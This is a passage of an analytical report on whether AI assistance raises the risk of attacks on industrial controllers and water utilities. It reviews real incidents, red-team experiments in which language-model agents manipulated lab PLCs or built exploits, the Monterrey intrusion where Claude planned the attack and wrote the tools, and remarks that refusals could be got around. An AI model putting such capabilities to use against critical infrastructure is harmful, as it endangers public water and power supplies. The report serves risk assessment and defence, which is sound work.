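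FrostyGoop, the malware that Wylie later tried to re-create with AI coding assistants, needed even less protocol work. It sends ordinary Modbus commands, for which specifications and free libraries have existed for decades. Dragos linked it to a January 2024 attack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, that left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for about two days in freezing weather. The commands made the company's controllers report wrong measurements and malfunction.

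The attackers still had to get into the company's network and learn which controllers it used and which values to change. Dragos believed they had broken in about nine months before the attack, possibly through a flaw in a router connected to the internet. Cold radiators were enough to cause serious hardship, so the attackers did not need to damage a boiler or hide from the operators. This is the clearest case of attackers causing such hardship with a simple tool and an open protocol, but the months between the suspected break-in and the attack suggest it was not easy.

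### Attacks with the manufacturers' own software

Some attackers needed hardly any malware. In November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, began breaking into controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. US agencies said at the time that the attackers had probably used default passwords on devices connected to the internet. The group compromised at least 75 devices and replaced their control logic with its own, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other agencies. Screens at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, showed anti-Israel messages. The attackers apparently chose their targets by manufacturer, so they did not need to know what each controller operated.

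The same advisory covers a technically more ambitious campaign that Iran-affiliated attackers have run against American PLCs since at least March 2026. The attackers use the manufacturers' programming software to connect to a controller and copy its project file, which contains its logic and settings. They have then altered or deleted logic, falsified the data on operators' screens, and disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. At one site, the FBI found that they had preserved the logic that other equipment depended on but overridden the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

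This weakens Wylie's argument that attackers would probably have to break into a plant's network to study it, at least for exposed controllers. Here the attackers could download some of the information they needed from the device they wanted to change. A project file can show which conditions trigger an alarm, though not the size of a tank or where an overflow pipe leads. An attacker still has to understand an unfamiliar program well enough to disable one part and leave the rest running. That takes experience with control logic, which a novice would lack, though an AI system might partly make up for it.

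The seven agencies write that the activity caused operational disruption and financial loss "in a few cases".

The campaign also took preparation. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarizes research by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 attributes the campaign to CyberAv3ngers and counts more than 65 rented servers, many of them copies of a single Windows installation that included genuine engineering software. Every month between March and June 2026, the group added support for another family of industrial products to one server. The group never relied on a previously unknown flaw, because the controllers were reachable from the internet. Most of the 18 months seem to have gone into assembling and running legitimate software for several brands, laborious work that requires little invention.

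### The water-system lockouts of July 2026

On July 26 and 27, 2026, someone attacked control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The attackers reached programmable logic controllers (PLCs) over the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued with the Environmental Protection Agency, names two older Rockwell product lines and reports incidents in at least seven states. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding.

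This was about the simplest attack that could still interrupt a water supply. The attackers did not need to understand the control logic or know what a PLC controlled. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (Jenna McLaughlin, NPR, 2026) reports that many of the devices still had their default usernames and passwords. The FBI also noticed that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked at one utility could work at the next. However, one organization found altered control logic at several sites, which suggests that some of the attackers went beyond this simple method.

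The harm from a lockout depended mostly on the site. A utility could lose only its view of a tank, or it could lose control of a pump. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped and the city asked residents to save water. Workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that Plymouth lost communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but kept them running by hand. The consequences lasted longer elsewhere, and CISA reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations".

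The scale is uncertain because the counts measure different things:

- Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) gives figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, of 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and three in Georgia.
- CISA counted more than 100 exposed water-sector systems that attackers targeted during July, most often PLCs connected directly to a mobile modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).
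- CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* puts the total at 100 municipalities in at least 12 states.

These figures do not show how many towns lost water. FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota* explains that the state's officials used "impacted" for any system where they found malicious activity. AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water systems* (2026) reports that an official in Michigan said all nine systems were operating safely. Even so, Rob Lee, who heads Dragos, told NPR that he could not recall "this many targets at once with operational impact".

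The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on July 31 that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion. NPR's McLaughlin wrote on August 12 that no Iranian group had taken credit. CSIS says that CyberAv3ngers claimed the attacks, perhaps after that date. A claim would not prove that the group carried them out, since it has an interest in looking powerful.

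By early December 2026, researchers had linked the suspected attackers to AI, but had not linked AI to the lockouts. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, reported for Axios on December 2 that researchers had found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. The Israeli news site ynet, covering that report in *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, says that CyberAv3ngers has built AI models into its attack infrastructure, but that AI's part in carrying out the attacks remains unclear. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks on critical infrastructure technology*, reports that US agencies have not identified the attackers behind the AI-written scripts in the August warning about Siemens controllers.

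The attackers behind the lockouts may therefore have used AI without anyone detecting it, but they did not need it. CyberAv3ngers had already reached exposed PLCs and replaced their logic in 2023, which is harder than changing a password.

### Was the public record enough?

The table shows what each group could take from public sources and what it had to make or find out itself. "Public" includes software that anyone can buy from the manufacturer.

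| Case | Public | Built by the attackers | Learned about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton (2017) | Tools for breaking into ordinary computers | Malware for one make of safety controller | The route to the safety system and the controllers in use |
| PIPEDREAM (2022) | Standard protocols, default passwords, a known driver flaw | Attack modules and a program for Omron PLCs | Unknown, since the agencies described no attack |
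| COSMICENERGY (2023) | Analyses of Industroyer, protocol libraries | A program that sends switching commands | Left to the user: addresses, passwords and the value for each switch |
| Unitronics (2023) | Scan data, default passwords, engineering software | Replacement control logic | Little beyond the device's address and model |
| FrostyGoop (2024) | Modbus specifications and libraries | A small program that sends Modbus commands | A way into the network, and which values to change |
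| Iran-affiliated campaign (2026) | Scan data, engineering software | A network of servers, altered control logic | Each controller's program, copied from the device |
| Water lockouts (2026) | Scan data, default passwords | Little, apart from altered logic at one organization | Little beyond the device's address and model |

The public record was nearly enough for the Unitronics intrusions and the lockouts. CSIS describes the water attacks as opportunistic and not "strategic, well planned, or sophisticated". If a similar group wants to disrupt whichever small utilities it can reach, AI can do little to raise its chance of success at any one of them. These cases are good evidence for the view that AI adds little.

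These cases provide limited support because none of the attackers is known to have been a novice. Investigators attribute or tentatively link most of the cases to state-backed groups, which can pay for staff, servers and time to practise. The lockouts show that an attack can be technically simple, but not how many untrained people could find the right devices, install the right software and get it to connect.

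Attackers who already succeed often could also work faster and reach more targets. An attacker who needs an hour for each controller can reach more of them by automating most of the steps. AI could write the software for that, but so could an ordinary programmer, and the job is easier for both because many utilities have similar installations. AI might make more difference to the kind of tampering that the FBI found, where someone had to understand one site's logic before changing it, because doing that at 100 sites means reading 100 different programs.

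Triton, by contrast, took a great deal of technical work that AI could have sped up. Its developers had to work out an undocumented protocol and write reliable software for a specialized controller. It is less clear that AI would have shortened the year the attackers spent inside the victim's networks, because part of that time went to avoiding detection. They worked on the controllers outside normal hours so that fewer employees would be there to respond to an alarm.

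### Why attacks stayed rare

Waterfall counted only 57 damaging attacks worldwide in 2025. If a lack of information had been holding attackers back, the public record should have led to many more. On this argument, an AI system that makes the same information easier to obtain would change little.

But attacks would be just as rare if many people wanted to carry them out but lacked the skill, which AI might supply. Choosing between these explanations requires cases where people clearly had the ability and held back, or where their motives changed while the difficulty stayed about the same.

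Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to China, is an example of the first kind. The officials say it has hidden inside American infrastructure for years and kept its access for a possible conflict. Such a group has already overcome one of the main obstacles, and it is plausibly waiting because it fears retaliation. Harrington's point that criminals prefer money to damage would explain why another group of capable people holds back.

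Iran comes close to being a case of the second kind. According to CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, Iranian hackers got into the systems of a small dam outside New York City in 2013, with little effect on its operation. Iranian attacks on American industrial equipment remained occasional for years, then became far more numerous after war between the two countries began in early 2026. The seven agencies think the escalation was probably a response to the war. Experts cited in NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, see a growing willingness to attack physical systems.

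Little else about the task had changed. Default passwords and exposed PLCs were as useful in 2023 as in 2026, and Censys' counts of exposed hosts had barely grown since 2024. AI models improved greatly over the same period, so the timing can't rule out that they contributed. But the lockouts used methods no harder than those of 2023, so the war is the better explanation for them. The war may not explain the whole campaign as well, because the group had also learned to work with more brands and to alter logic more selectively.

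The need for access also limits attackers. The lockouts affected devices that anyone could reach from the internet, whereas the Triton and Lviv attackers had to work their way through a victim's network. Public papers on PLCs are of little help with that step, which depends more on general hacking skills. An AI system that is good at breaking into office networks could therefore make industrial attacks more common without any special knowledge of controllers.

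Some attacks do not appear in the counts. Small utilities may never learn why a pump stopped, and state officials told NPR that they could still see little of what happens on local systems. Operators who switch quickly to manual control can also keep an attack from causing more than a minor fault. In November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that Iranian attacks had historically "been localized and caused minimal damage", according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The damage stayed small partly because people ran the pumps by hand and partly because of the attackers' limits.

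The rarity of such attacks is therefore weak evidence about what AI adds. For a government that can already disrupt exposed utilities, the decision to attack matters more than a better tool. AI would matter most for people who want to attack and can reach a device but don't know what to do next.

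## Experiments that test what AI adds

Records of past attacks seldom show how the same attacker would have done with different tools. Experimenters can choose the tools, the task and the information supplied. In 2026, several groups tested language models on industrial equipment. With an expert's help, one model adapted an attack to a new controller. Other models wrote attack scripts, though some were for the wrong manufacturer's equipment, and agents worked out unpublished details of laboratory controllers by themselves. None of these groups reported giving the same task to people without AI, so their results show what AI can do but not how much it adds to what people can do without it.

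### Experts building tools with AI

In a September 2026 experiment, Forescout tried to make a working exploit for one WAGO controller work on a related model. Its researchers had already developed the exploit, and they had the related model's firmware and a physical unit. A researcher worked with Claude, which could run analysis software, write code and test it on that unit.

The researcher started with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to find a flaw in one part of the firmware. It pointed to a different weakness from the known one, which the researchers think may be new. A later session produced an exploit that did not work, but its notes helped the next session find the right part of the firmware. The researcher repeatedly steered Claude away from dead ends. Claude then crashed the PLC, but making the PLC run code of the attacker's choice took much longer. The researcher switched to Claude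 Opus 4.6, which can work with more text at once, told it to ask for help when it was unsure, and showed it where the flaw was.

The session for this final stage lasted 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in fees. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that working code took eight hours "in total", but Forescout's figure excludes the earlier sessions. Claude and the researcher spent most of the time on one problem specific to the new model. Once they had solved it, Claude wrote two working demonstration programs in 12 minutes.

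AI therefore probably helped more with some parts of the work than with others. Claude wrote routine code very quickly, but the difficult part took hours even with an expert present. The fee of about $500 came on top of the specialist's time, though it would be trivial if it replaced several days of a specialist's work. Forescout conceded that the researcher might have been faster alone, but that is an opinion about one person, and nobody repeated the work without AI to test it.

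The researcher then asked Claude to extend the exploit so that an attacker could keep controlling the PLC remotely. Claude tried increasingly complex programs, and one of them overwrote permanent memory and destroyed the device. A novice with only one PLC would have had to stop or buy another. Forescout thinks better tools for observing the PLC's memory would probably have made failed attempts easier to diagnose.

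In an October 2025 post, Jimmy Wylie of Dragos announced a talk on what looks like an easier task, using AI to make a tool like FrostyGoop, which sends ordinary commands over an open protocol (Wylie, 2025). He was most interested in the question "just how easy is it?" Two weeks before the talk, Wylie (2026) wrote that he had been building industrial malware with AI tools. Neither post contains results.

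The results come from IIoT World's summary of Wylie's February 2026 talk. According to the site, coding assistants including Claude speed up the work but struggle with the details of DNP3, a protocol common in electricity and water utilities. The site calls DNP3 proprietary, but it is a published standard, so secrecy can't explain the difficulty. The summary does not report how long Wylie took, how many attempts failed or how much code he wrote himself. It supports the general claim that AI saved time but doesn't show how much.

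Wylie is also a specialist. Dragos' *Jimmy Wylie*, a staff profile, credits him with more than 15 years in malware analysis and related work, and names him as lead analyst on PIPEDREAM and Triton. He would notice many mistakes that a beginner would miss, so the difficulties in both experiments are better evidence about novices than the successes are. If a specialist has to intervene repeatedly, a novice with the same model will probably get stuck, but a specialist's success doesn't show that a novice could repeat it.

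### Scripts for the wrong controller

Cook and colleagues (2026), in *With Power comes Responsibility*, had five general-purpose language models write scripts for a range of attack techniques on PLCs from three manufacturers. According to *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (Rashid, Hira and Rath, 2026), Cook's team varied how much the models were told about the target and tried generated scripts on live controllers. Zhou and colleagues note that the PLCs were real but were not connected to a running process. A working script therefore shows that a controller responded, but not that the attack would have had a physical effect, such as making a tank overflow.

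In November 2026, Rashid and colleagues published an audit of 883 of these scripts. They checked whether each one used a protocol library suited to the manufacturer of its intended target, but did not run the scripts. Snap7, for example, communicates with Siemens controllers, so a script that uses it against a Schneider PLC will usually fail, although a gateway between the two could let it work.

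About 20% of the scripts used an unsuitable library. The researchers' main estimate is lower, at 14.2%. It covers only scripts with a single clear target and counts a mismatch only if the script used the library to communicate. The most common mismatch, which occurred 73 times, was using snap7 in scripts for Schneider equipment.

These mistakes are harder to spot than the invented names that Wylie found in ZionSiphon. In a smaller sample, 28 of the 29 scripts with this kind of error used only libraries and functions that exist. Such a script may install and start normally, then fail when it tries to communicate with the PLC. An engineer who knows the equipment could see the mistake from the library's name, but a novice might spend hours checking the network, the address or a security setting instead.

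The true rate could be higher or lower than 14.2%. Rashid and colleagues took the intended target from file names, some of which may be wrong. Among scripts whose own text also identified the target, the rate was 23.9% by file name and 11.6% by text. They could check only 7 of 24 common industrial libraries, so they may have missed other mismatches. The remaining scripts did not necessarily work, since a script can use the right library and still change the wrong value.

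A failed script is also only a first attempt, and an agent can correct its own errors without a user.

### Agents on real controllers

PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026, tested agents that could try something, see the result and adjust. The researchers took PLCs from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi and connected each one to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a heated tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four linked tanks. Five models (GPT 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7) attempted every combination of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

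Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful objective and a limited view of the process's measurements. It could write and run programs and use public protocol libraries. The researchers withheld which protocol the PLC used, how its values were labelled and what its control program did. Each run allowed up to 100 actions and one hour, with no human help.

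The single-tank objective was to keep the level above 85% for 30 seconds. The four-tank objective was harder because one tank had to stay above 85% while another stayed between 45% and 60%. The researchers judged success from independent records of the network traffic and the process, not from the agents' own claims.

The agents achieved the objective in 75 runs, or 31.3%. The table shows how many runs reached each stage.

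| Stage | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the service through which the PLC communicates | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process used | 137 |
| Kept the process in a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Sustained the full objective for 30 seconds | 75 |

In 98 of the failed runs, the agent never obtained valid data from the PLC. In another 62, it changed a relevant value but could not sustain the objective. In only five did it obtain valid data but fail to change a relevant value. Once an agent could read from one of these PLCs, it could nearly always change a relevant value, which is expected because the PLCs were set up to accept unauthenticated changes.

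#### Communicating with the PLC

How often agents managed to communicate depended strongly on the controller. They read valid data in all 60 runs on the Siemens S7-300 and 58 of 60 on the Schneider PLC, but in only 12 of 60 on each of the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi PLCs. Every agent found the right service on the Beckhoff PLC, but most could not set up a working connection. On the Mitsubishi PLC, most never found the service.

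Published research covers Siemens PLCs much more thoroughly than Mitsubishi ones, so these results are consistent with models doing better where more research is public. They don't prove it, because the PLCs also differed in their protocols, software and connection requirements, and a person would probably find some of them harder than others too.

The researchers also ran a version of the test in which software imitated the PLC and every process used the same familiar protocol, Modbus. Using one protocol helped agents reach the process, and they changed a relevant value in all 60 runs, compared with 137 of 240 on the physical PLCs. But it did not help them control the process. After a relevant change, they succeeded 50.0% of the time with the software and 54.7% with the physical PLCs.

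#### Controlling the process

Results in the physical stage depended heavily on the model. GPT 5.5 achieved the objective in 38 of 48 runs, while the other four models together achieved it in 37 of 192. In runs where the model changed a relevant value, GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of 40 and the others in 37 of 97. GPT 5.5 had more trouble communicating with an unfamiliar PLC than controlling the process.

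This is evidence against the view that physical effects will remain difficult to cause whatever AI can do, but it is limited. The processes were small, and the researchers chose conditions that the control programs did not fully prevent. In the single-tank process, for example, automatic recovery began at 90%, so an agent could meet the 85% objective without triggering it. A float switch that stopped the pump at 80% would have made that objective much harder. The study did not test damage to equipment or effects across a whole plant.

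Attacks that required more precision also failed more often. On the two PLCs that almost every agent could communicate with, the four weaker models succeeded in 15 of 24 single-tank runs, where they had to raise one level, but only 3 of 24 four-tank runs, where they had to raise one level while holding another within limits.

Agents did better when they had more information about the process. The researchers repeated 90 runs on the Siemens and Schneider PLCs and gave the agents more measurements, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent behaviour. Among runs with a relevant change, the success rate rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89). The success rate for reading from the PLC could not improve because the agents already did this every time.

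In a real attack, the extra information might come from an operator's screen or from files stolen from the plant. Someone who finds an exposed PLC through a scanning service may have neither. The agents benefited from more information about the process, just as people would, which gives some support to Wylie's argument about plant knowledge.

#### Human help and defences

Nobody intervened during the runs, but the researchers had prepared the agents well. They instructed the agents to make small tests, check the process after each change and review their software settings after an error. They also built tools for observing the process. A novice who types a single request into a chatbot would have none of this preparation, but an experienced person could do it once and share it with others.

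The success rates might also understate what the models could do, because the researchers counted a model's refusal to continue as a failure. An attacker might get around the refusals or use a model that refuses less often.

PLCBench had no defenders. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *GridStratLLM*, addressed part of that gap by checking attack plans from four models against two network monitoring products, one of them commercial. They also recorded 436 attacks in a laboratory over about 24 hours to help others train detection systems. They did not measure how much the models helped an attacker.

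### Tests on power substations

Equipment in a modern power substation can be easier for an outsider to interpret than a PLC with numbered registers. An international standard, IEC 61850, specifies names for many functions, so someone who knows the standard can recognize some of them by name. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on 81 tasks with this kind of equipment. The model had to interpret configuration files in 30 tasks, interpret recorded network traffic in another 30, and interact with a device imitated in software in the other 21.

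The models were good at reading files. GPT-5.1, the strongest of the five tested, completed 95.7% of the file tasks with ordinary command-line tools, but only 60.1% of the tasks that involved a live device. When the researchers gave the models ready-made functions for the substation protocols, GPT-5.1's score on live tasks rose to 98.1%. Qwen3.5, which anyone can download, improved even more, from 25.5% to 82.4%.

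The models were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from software that people had written. Part of the uplift from a model combined with such software therefore comes from the software. This distinction may not matter to a novice who gets both in one package, but it matters a great deal when assessing a language model on its own, because a person might also do much better with the ready-made functions and no AI.

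The median CritBench run with GPT-5.1 took 25 seconds and cost $0.03, while the final stage of Forescout's work cost more than $500. Most CritBench tasks were small and clearly defined, and the test environment was ready before the model started. Forescout's task was much more open-ended, with no source code and only limited ways to see why the PLC had failed.

Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial system, which involves a longer sequence of steps. Zhou and colleagues classify the institute's tests as measuring whether an agent reaches a set objective in a simulated network, not whether it can keep a physical process in a harmful state. The institute's result is therefore better evidence than PLCBench about carrying out a whole intrusion, but weaker evidence about what may happen at the end of one.

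### Recalling published facts and discovering new ones

A model can help an attacker by recalling published facts, such as the structure of a Modbus message, or by discovering facts about a particular target, such as which register holds the pump command at one waterworks.

The experiments tested different mixtures of recall and discovery. The scripts that Rashid and colleagues audited depended largely on recall, because a model has to know which library suits which manufacturer. Many of the scripts' errors were failures to use published facts correctly. CritBench required both, because the standard explained what the names meant but the model had to find them in a file or on a device.

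Although the public libraries could encode messages for each of the four protocols, PLCBench required the agents to find out which protocol the PLC used and which of its values affected the process. The agents could not have learned from any paper or manual how the researchers had labelled those values. The fourth question dividing the main views is whether AI can supply what was never published, and PLCBench shows that it can for this kind of fact under laboratory conditions.

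That result doesn't extend to every unpublished fact. The researchers told the agents what kind of process the PLC controlled and what outcome to aim for. At a real waterworks, an attacker might have to find out that the PLC controls a tank and whether raising the level would cause flooding. Changing a register and watching a sensor might reveal which value starts the pump, but it wouldn't reveal an overflow pipe unless the water reached it.

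The discoveries may also have been easier than they would be at a large plant. The controllers ran programs written for the experiment, and agents that changed a relevant value typically did so by their 18th action, which suggests that the agents had few candidate values to search through. The researchers counted a change as relevant if it affected a value the process used, even if the agent found that value by luck.

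In Forescout's experiment, Claude and the researcher instead worked out details of one PLC model's firmware that the earlier exploit did not contain. Those details are the same on every unit with that firmware, so whoever finds them can put them in an exploit module for others to use. Facts about one plant's registers are much less reusable, so an agent that can discover them with little effort at each plant could be useful even to an expert who could do it by hand.

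### The missing comparison with people

The table compares the main experiments. "Human help" covers both preparation and assistance during the task. All five date from 2026.

| Study | Models | Material supplied | Human help | Result | Same task without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forescout | Claude Sonnet 4.6, then Opus 4.6 | Exploit for a related PLC, firmware, a physical PLC | An expert steered the work throughout | The exploit worked on the new model, but a later attempt destroyed the PLC | No |
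| Wylie | Coding assistants including Claude | Not reported | An expert carried out the work | Faster development, with difficulties over protocol details | None reported |
| Cook and colleagues | Five general-purpose models | Three levels of information about the target | Researchers wrote the prompts | A later audit found an unsuitable library in about one script in seven | None reported |
| Keppler and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 | Files, recorded traffic or an imitation device | Researchers built special tools for some runs | Good at reading files, and at live tasks with the special tools | No |
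| Zhou and colleagues | GPT 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 | Public libraries, a process description and measurements | Researchers wrote instructions and built tools, but did not intervene | 75 of 240 runs achieved the objective | No |

Zhou and colleagues ran two checks without AI. They first let each process run for an hour with no interference, and none reached the harmful condition, which shows that the processes did not fail by themselves. They then ran a program written with full knowledge of the PLC's labels and settings. It achieved the objective on every combination of PLC and process, so a broken test setup does not explain the agents' failures.

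Neither check shows how well a technician without that inside knowledge, or a simple program that tested one value after another, would do. If such a program succeeded as often as GPT 5.5, AI would add little to the search itself, although it could still save a novice from writing the program. Zhou and colleagues did not run SABOT, the 2012 program that matched variables to equipment, or any similar program on their PLCs.

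The audit of AI-written scripts came a little closer to comparing AI with people. Rashid and colleagues found no mismatched libraries in 28 human-written files whose intended target they could identify. With so few files, the true mismatch rate among people could be as high as 12%. The comparison was also unfair to the models because most of the human-written collection was the libraries' own code and tests, which naturally use the right library.

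*AttackLLM* (Ahmed, 2025) makes a more direct comparison with human work, between attack patterns from language models and 36 attack scenarios that experts designed for a water-treatment testbed. The patterns were meant for testing systems that detect attacks, because realistic examples are scarce and expensive to produce. The study is relevant to whether models can replace some of an expert's planning, but it does not show whether people with AI carry out more attacks successfully than people without it, since an attacker with a plan still needs a working connection to a PLC.

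### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than the ones in these experiments, and some of the tested models were no longer the latest when the results appeared. Forescout used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 but named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of frontier models. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 and used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol to help write their paper. The strongest model in CritBench, GPT-5.1, is older than GPT 5.5.

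Failures by older models become outdated faster than successes do. If a coding assistant struggled with DNP3 in early 2026, a later one may not, but whatever an agent achieved on a laboratory PLC in August 2026 remains possible. Success rates in PLCBench ranged from 10% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 79% for GPT 5.5, so an average across the five models can be a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the best one.

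A newer, better model may make fewer mistakes with protocol libraries and need less help from an expert, but it still needs access to a plant's private information.

The missing baseline will also stay valid longer than the AI results. A better model can raise the success rate with AI, but what novices can do with manuals, public software libraries and a PLC changes much less from month to month. Researchers could measure this baseline once, on a task such as those in PLCBench, and compare several generations of models against it.

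## AI use in attacks on industrial operators

Four cases from 2024 to 2026 give some idea of how attackers have used AI against industrial operators. Investigators have not linked AI to physical damage in any of them. The quality of the evidence varies widely. In one case, researchers recovered hundreds of the attacker's own files, while in another, analysts inferred AI use from mistakes in the malware.

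### CyberAv3ngers and ChatGPT, 2024

In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that appeared to belong to CyberAv3ngers, the Iran-linked group that had broken into Unitronics controllers the year before. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) lists 17 kinds of request from these accounts. Six concerned industrial equipment or the companies that use it. The users asked for the default passwords of two products and for a program that communicates over Modbus. They also asked which industrial routers are common in Jordan, which electricity companies and PLCs the country has, and which industrial protocols can connect to the internet. The other 11 were general programming and hacking requests, such as to explain why a script returned an error or how to disguise code.

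All of this was available without AI. Manuals list default passwords, and free Modbus libraries have existed for years. OpenAI concluded that its models had given the group only "limited, incremental capabilities" that people could already get from public tools.

That judgement covers only what was available, so it leaves open how long CyberAv3ngers would have needed to find the answers elsewhere and whether it would have got its scripts to run. The group's past attacks partly answer those questions, since it had already replaced control logic in 2023 and was hardly a novice. OpenAI could see the group's questions but not what the group did with the answers. It also has an interest in finding that its product added little, although it published enough of the requests for readers to form their own view.

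The judgement also reflects the AI models of its time. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), which covers more than 20 operations the company disrupted that year, found no "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create new malware. OpenAI considered this consistent with its assessment that GPT-4o did not materially advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities. The abilities of a model that answers one question at a time are a poor guide to those of agents that run software and correct their own errors.

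### The Monterrey water utility, 2026

The fullest record of AI use comes from the break-in at a Mexican water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that an unknown attacker compromised the utility and 11 government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos to help analyse the part about the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

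The attacker had Claude plan the intrusion, write the tools and revise them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the attacker collected and produced structured summaries in Spanish. The main tool Claude wrote was a 17,000-line script with 49 modules for jobs such as mapping a network and collecting passwords. Another program, for controlling compromised machines, went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos found that the tools relied on publicly documented techniques.

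Most of that work concerned office computers. The attacker asked Claude to gather information about the utility's internal office network and had not set out to reach industrial equipment. Claude found a server that passes data between the control systems and the office, and recognized it as a possible way into the OT network, though nobody had told it anything about industrial systems. It studied the manufacturer's documentation and then tried many passwords, some factory defaults and others based on information about the utility. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

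The manufacturer's public documentation explains what the server does. Claude discovered that this particular network had one, which was an unpublished fact about a target, like those the agents in PLCBench discovered. But this discovery was much easier, because ordinary scanning tools can list the servers on a network, and an industrial engineer would probably have recognized the product's name.

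Claude identified the server as important, which is different from answering a question, because someone who doesn't know that such gateways exist wouldn't think to ask about one. This help is most useful to people who are good at breaking into office networks but know nothing about industrial ones. Dragos points out that such people far outnumber attackers who specialize in OT, and that AI could lead them towards industrial targets. WaterISAC, the water sector's organization for sharing threat information, also says in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that AI enlarges the group of people who could target OT, but it describes attacks with AI as "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated".

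Dragos's blog post says that the attacker "did not demonstrate meaningful knowledge" of industrial systems. The page that introduces the full report makes a stronger claim: "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." The recovered files are good evidence for the first claim but less conclusive about the second, because a person who leaves the technical work to Claude has little chance to show what they know.

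Dragos also estimates that Claude identified the server within hours of the attacker entering the office network, and that a person working by hand would typically have taken much longer. This is an informed opinion, because its analysts have seen many intrusions, but they don't say how much longer.

The failed login is weak evidence that utilities are safe from this kind of attacker. If the server had still used a factory password, the same work by Claude might have let the attacker in. The attacker would then have needed to find out what the server could control, which pumps and valves mattered, and what changing them would do. The case provides no evidence about how much Claude could have helped with those steps.

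### Three readings of ZionSiphon

ZionSiphon, the malware with the invented file names, was discovered as a file rather than through damage at a plant. A copy first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, on June 29, 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). That was a few days after the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. If a language model helped write the malware, the model was from mid-2025 or earlier.

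The first analysis, published by the security company Darktrace in April 2026, described malware that seemed to target Israeli water treatment and desalination plants and to interfere with chlorine and pressure controls. Darktrace's analysts thought it might be a "developmental build", as SecureWorld reported, but they saw it as a sign of growing experimentation with attacks on industrial systems.

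Dragos thought that the analysis and the news coverage had overstated the danger. Both sides knew that an error in the targeting check kept the program from running as intended, and both thought the error would be easy to fix. Dragos argued that fixing it would achieve little because the rest of the code was also broken. Its Modbus communication was unrealistic, and even the parts for spreading by USB stick and deleting itself contained mistakes. Dragos wanted defenders to spend their limited time on groups that had already broken into water utilities.

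The two companies largely disagree about what the malware means. Darktrace focused on what its makers were trying to do, which may matter if they or others improve, while Dragos assessed the program's potential effect on a plant and found that it could do nothing significant.

Dragos considers the invented names likely guesses by a language model, while DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) treats the water-treatment file names as the strongest evidence of deliberate targeting. Both could be right, because the names show what kind of plant the makers had in mind but not that they had ever seen such a plant's software.

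DomainTools also suspects a language model helped, because the program combines convincing water-treatment vocabulary with very little working industrial code. But it calls this evidence "not determinative" and thinks people directed the work overall. This caution is reasonable, because a programmer who had never worked at a desalination plant might also make up plausible file names. Investigators can't tell from the finished program whether a person or a model made them up, though chat logs could show this if anyone recovered them.

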